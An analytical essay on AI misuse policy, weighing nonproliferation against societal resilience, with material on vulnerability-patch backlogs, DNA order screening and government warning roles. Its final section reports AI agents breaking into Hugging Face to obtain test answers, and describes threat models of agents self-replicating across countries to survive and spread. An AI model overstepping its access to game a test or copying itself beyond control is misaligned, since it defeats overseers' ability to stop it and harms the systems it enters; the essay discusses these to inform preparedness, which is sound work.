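Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued for preparation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people will attempt them, but she objects to nonproliferation as the remedy.

A policy can target the frontier as it moves, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Training frontier models takes enormous computing clusters, so a government can find the few companies that do it. But a fixed capability needs less computing power over time. Toner says a capability that requires a world-class cluster often requires only a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains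 traces of uranium. Controls meant to prevent misuse have to target a fixed capability, so they would become more invasive and less effective over time.

Toner calls the time to prepare for a dangerous capability an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee the capability and ends when it is widely available. It can therefore be longer than the lag between hosted and open-weight models, which starts only when a hosted model has the capability. A government can lengthen the buffer by forecasting better or by delaying the spread, and Toner supports limited delays for this reason. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

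*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes more systematically what people could do with the time. It traces a harm through five stages: somebody develops a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Rules on models address the first two stages, while adaptation takes those as given and addresses the last three. The table uses the paper's examples for cyberattacks and sorts some of Toner's suggestions for biology in the same way.

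| Type of adaptation | Attack on critical infrastructure | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or costlier | Agreements to bring attackers abroad to justice | Checks on orders for DNA |
| Defence, which makes an attempt less likely to succeed | AI tools for defenders, shared information about threats | Vaccines that work against many strains |
| Remedy, which limits the damage | Spare systems, rapid repairs, compensation | Early detection, protective equipment, rapid vaccine production |

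Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, go further than Toner. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the main approach to catastrophic risks. They defend this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* by arguing that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and that the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

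Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download one. They mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than an attacker does. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, since teenagers could once bring down major websites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

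Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central", alongside work on making the models safe.

### The case for nonproliferation

Toner was answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure in the second group.

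A pathogen multiplies by itself while scientists look for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. Power and water systems often run on software years out of date, because the operator can't shut them down for an update or the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is in a much better position.

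They want governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, companies to guard their weights and research, and providers to check the identity of people who want the most sensitive help. They focus on keeping weights from terrorists rather than from a rival superpower, because they think securing weights against a superpower would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They cite as precedent the cooperation between Cold War rivals to keep others from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

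The two sides disagree about three premises:

| Question | Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can governments keep a fixed capability scarce? | Only briefly, because its cost falls so fast | Yes, from terrorists, because AI needs chips that governments can track |
| Who gains more from wide access? | Often defenders, if they prepare | Attackers, in biology and critical infrastructure |
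| How intrusive would enforcement be? | More so every year, ending in control over what people may publish | Acceptable, since it extends existing export controls |

The evidence favours Toner on scarcity. Open-weight models have followed hosted ones within months, and a government can find a large data centre but not everyone with eight chips in a basement. The proposed ban on virologist models also needs a better test, because 13 open-weight models have already outscored human experts on a test about dangerous pathogens, yet none has been shown to be able to replace an expert in a laboratory. Who gains from access differs between software and biology.

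The positions are also closer than their titles suggest, since Toner wants some delay and Hendrycks and colleagues would let most technology spread. Özcan and colleagues combine the two by pairing investment in preparedness with release rules that get stricter as models get more dangerous. Similarly, Tse and colleagues include society's resilience among four factors for deciding how dangerous a published model may be.

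### Finding, fixing and installing patches

The best-documented attempt to give defenders early access is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has shared Mythos Preview with selected partners since 7 April 2026. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

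These companies have staff to fix their code. Much of the internet also depends on open-source software that a few volunteers maintain, and progress there has been far slower. Someone has to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is and report it before a maintainer can design a fix. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of this work, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records its figures for May.

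| Open-source flaws, running total | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years. This estimate overstates the danger, because Anthropic misses some fixes, many flaws are minor, and some reports are wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they reviewed, but most reports now go to maintainers without such a review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes the result for curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, whose maintainer examined 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

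VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. VulnCheck, a security company, found that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, and that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) replies that some of this criticism misreads the figures, and that the ledger leaves out what partners fix in their own products. The low number of exploited flaws is also ambiguous, since fixing a flaw in time prevents attacks on it. But even by Anthropic's higher count, only one in eight reported open-source flaws has a known patch.

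A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat, a software company that sells help with the problem, estimates in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* that the largest American companies take more than 40 days to install a critical patch. Together the two steps take about eight weeks, well under a lag of four months. Most of the delay therefore comes from the queue of flaws that nobody has started to fix, though a small hospital may take much longer than a large company to install a patch.

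The dashboard's November figures date from two days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they show what defenders had managed in nearly seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro may not be able to find the same flaws, but VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates. VulnCheck believes that other people find the same flaws while reports are pending, and attackers could do so too.

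Defenders now need more help with fixing flaws than with finding them. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in the tool's first three weeks. Red Hat and IBM have announced a $5 billion project, with 20,000 engineers, to find flaws in open-source software and supply tested patches. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, which would be reasonable if they could be sure attackers would slow down too.

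### DNA orders, surveillance and vaccines

One way to prepare for biological attacks is to control the many physical steps between a plan and an attack. An attacker has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master techniques that are hard to learn from written instructions. The 2026 laboratory trial supports this, since few novices completed the core tasks with or without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these controls work no matter where the attacker got the plan.

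DNA suppliers are the most promising place for such a control. A laboratory can order a stretch of DNA online and receive it by mail. A careful supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, then checks that the customer has a legitimate use for any match. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

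AI can also help someone disguise an order. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could rewrite toxin sequences so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software still missed about 3 percent of the versions most likely to work. That is a much better result than developers have achieved with safeguards on open-weight models, because a supplier can apply an improved filter to every later order.

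Federal policy has relied on conditions attached to research funding. A framework published in 2024 required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days. The AI Action Plan endorsed the same approach that July, but officials missed the deadline. Even a perfectly enforced grant condition would not bind a private buyer or a supplier with no federally funded customers.

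Surveillance means looking for an outbreak before doctors recognise it, for instance by testing sewage or samples from travellers. It is useful because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every week, finding an outbreak four weeks earlier leaves one-sixteenth as many cases to deal with. Surveillance also detects natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

Vaccines take longer. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record. A longer lag doesn't let anyone start a vaccine for an unknown engineered virus before it appears, but governments can use the lag to build factories, develop vaccines that cover whole families of viruses, and stockpile masks. In August 2025, the US health department instead began winding down almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, which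 scientists can redesign quickly.

### What only a federal government can supply

Companies can test their own models, but they can't examine a rival's unreleased model or consult classified knowledge about weapons. A government agency can do both. It could then warn hospitals or browser makers what open-weight models will probably be able to do some months later. AISI describes this lag as a "short window to prepare".

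The federal review set up in 2026 could become such a warning system, at least for cyber capability. But Lawfare argues that an arbitrary process with unknown standards is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer. Officials would also need to know who is exposed. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that tests of a model's capability alone predict risk poorly, and proposes also assessing a country's vulnerability and resilience.

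Incident reports would show which threats have arrived. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report when they lose control of a model, but preparing also requires reports from victims. If a hospital had to tell a federal agency how an attacker got in and which AI model the attacker seemed to have used, the agency could warn other hospitals within days. These reports would also give regulators evidence they now lack about whether attackers use hosted or open-weight models.

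Screening has to be mandatory because a DNA supplier that checks its customers pays for the checks and loses sales to one that doesn't. A state could regulate only its own market, whereas Congress could cover every American supplier, imported DNA, and the machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. A federal law wouldn't reach foreign suppliers with no American customers, so other countries would need similar laws.

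The simplest thing the federal government can contribute is money. According to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), Anthropic initially invited only about 40 organisations to test Mythos Preview, among them Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services. The nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance warned in April that the patches that followed would probably overwhelm security teams. A school district or a rural water company has few people to install them. Federal grants could pay for that work and for volunteer maintainers, since no AI company has a strong commercial reason to fund either.

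Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is bad at building resilience, which needs legislation, steady funding and cooperation between many agencies. Blocking a model takes one official and a letter, as the Commerce Department showed in June. Resilience therefore requires more state capacity than nonproliferation, even though it restricts companies less. This seriously weakens the case for relying on resilience and helps explain why governments have done so little to build it.

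### Harms that preparation may not stop

Delay and preparation depend on each other. If defenders begin work as soon as a hosted model shows a new capability, then:

months exposed = months of work needed − (lag + any added delay)

Suppose defenders need 12 months to prepare for a new capability, and the model's weights become public after six. If they start immediately, they are exposed for six months, and a rule that delayed publication by another three would cut this to three. If they wait until the weights are public to start, they are exposed for 12 months with or without the rule, which only delays the harm.

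Preparations for some harms may never be finished. An operator who can't update an old control system can still limit the damage by disconnecting it from the internet and keeping spare parts. A new pathogen is worse, because many people could die before a vaccine existed, and masks and surveillance would only slow the spread. Hendrycks and colleagues are most persuasive about pathogens. A narrow limit on publishing the most dangerous biological models and data is justified even if it lasts only a year or two, provided governments use the time to make screening work.

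In cyber security the lag can also be too short to help defenders, as GLM-5.3's attacks based on new Firefox patches suggest. Hellekson told TechTarget that, by some measures, attackers now exploit flaws a week before defenders know about them. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare. The best protection in these cases doesn't depend on any particular patch. Anthropic's update recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder.

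Systems that act outside anyone's control are the hardest case. Toner excludes them from her argument because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a single person could release a capable agent with instructions to survive and spread. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open weights make loss of control more likely than hosted models do. That is a fair account of the evidence so far, but a developer can shut down a model only on its own servers.

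When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped them with its own defences. That is somewhat encouraging, but those agents were only trying to get test answers. An agent that copied itself to computers in many countries would be much harder to stop, and one victim's good security would not end the attack. If the agent ran on a model as large as Kimi K3, cloud companies would have a chance of finding the copies and switching them off. They will lose that chance once a model with the same abilities can run on an ordinary computer.
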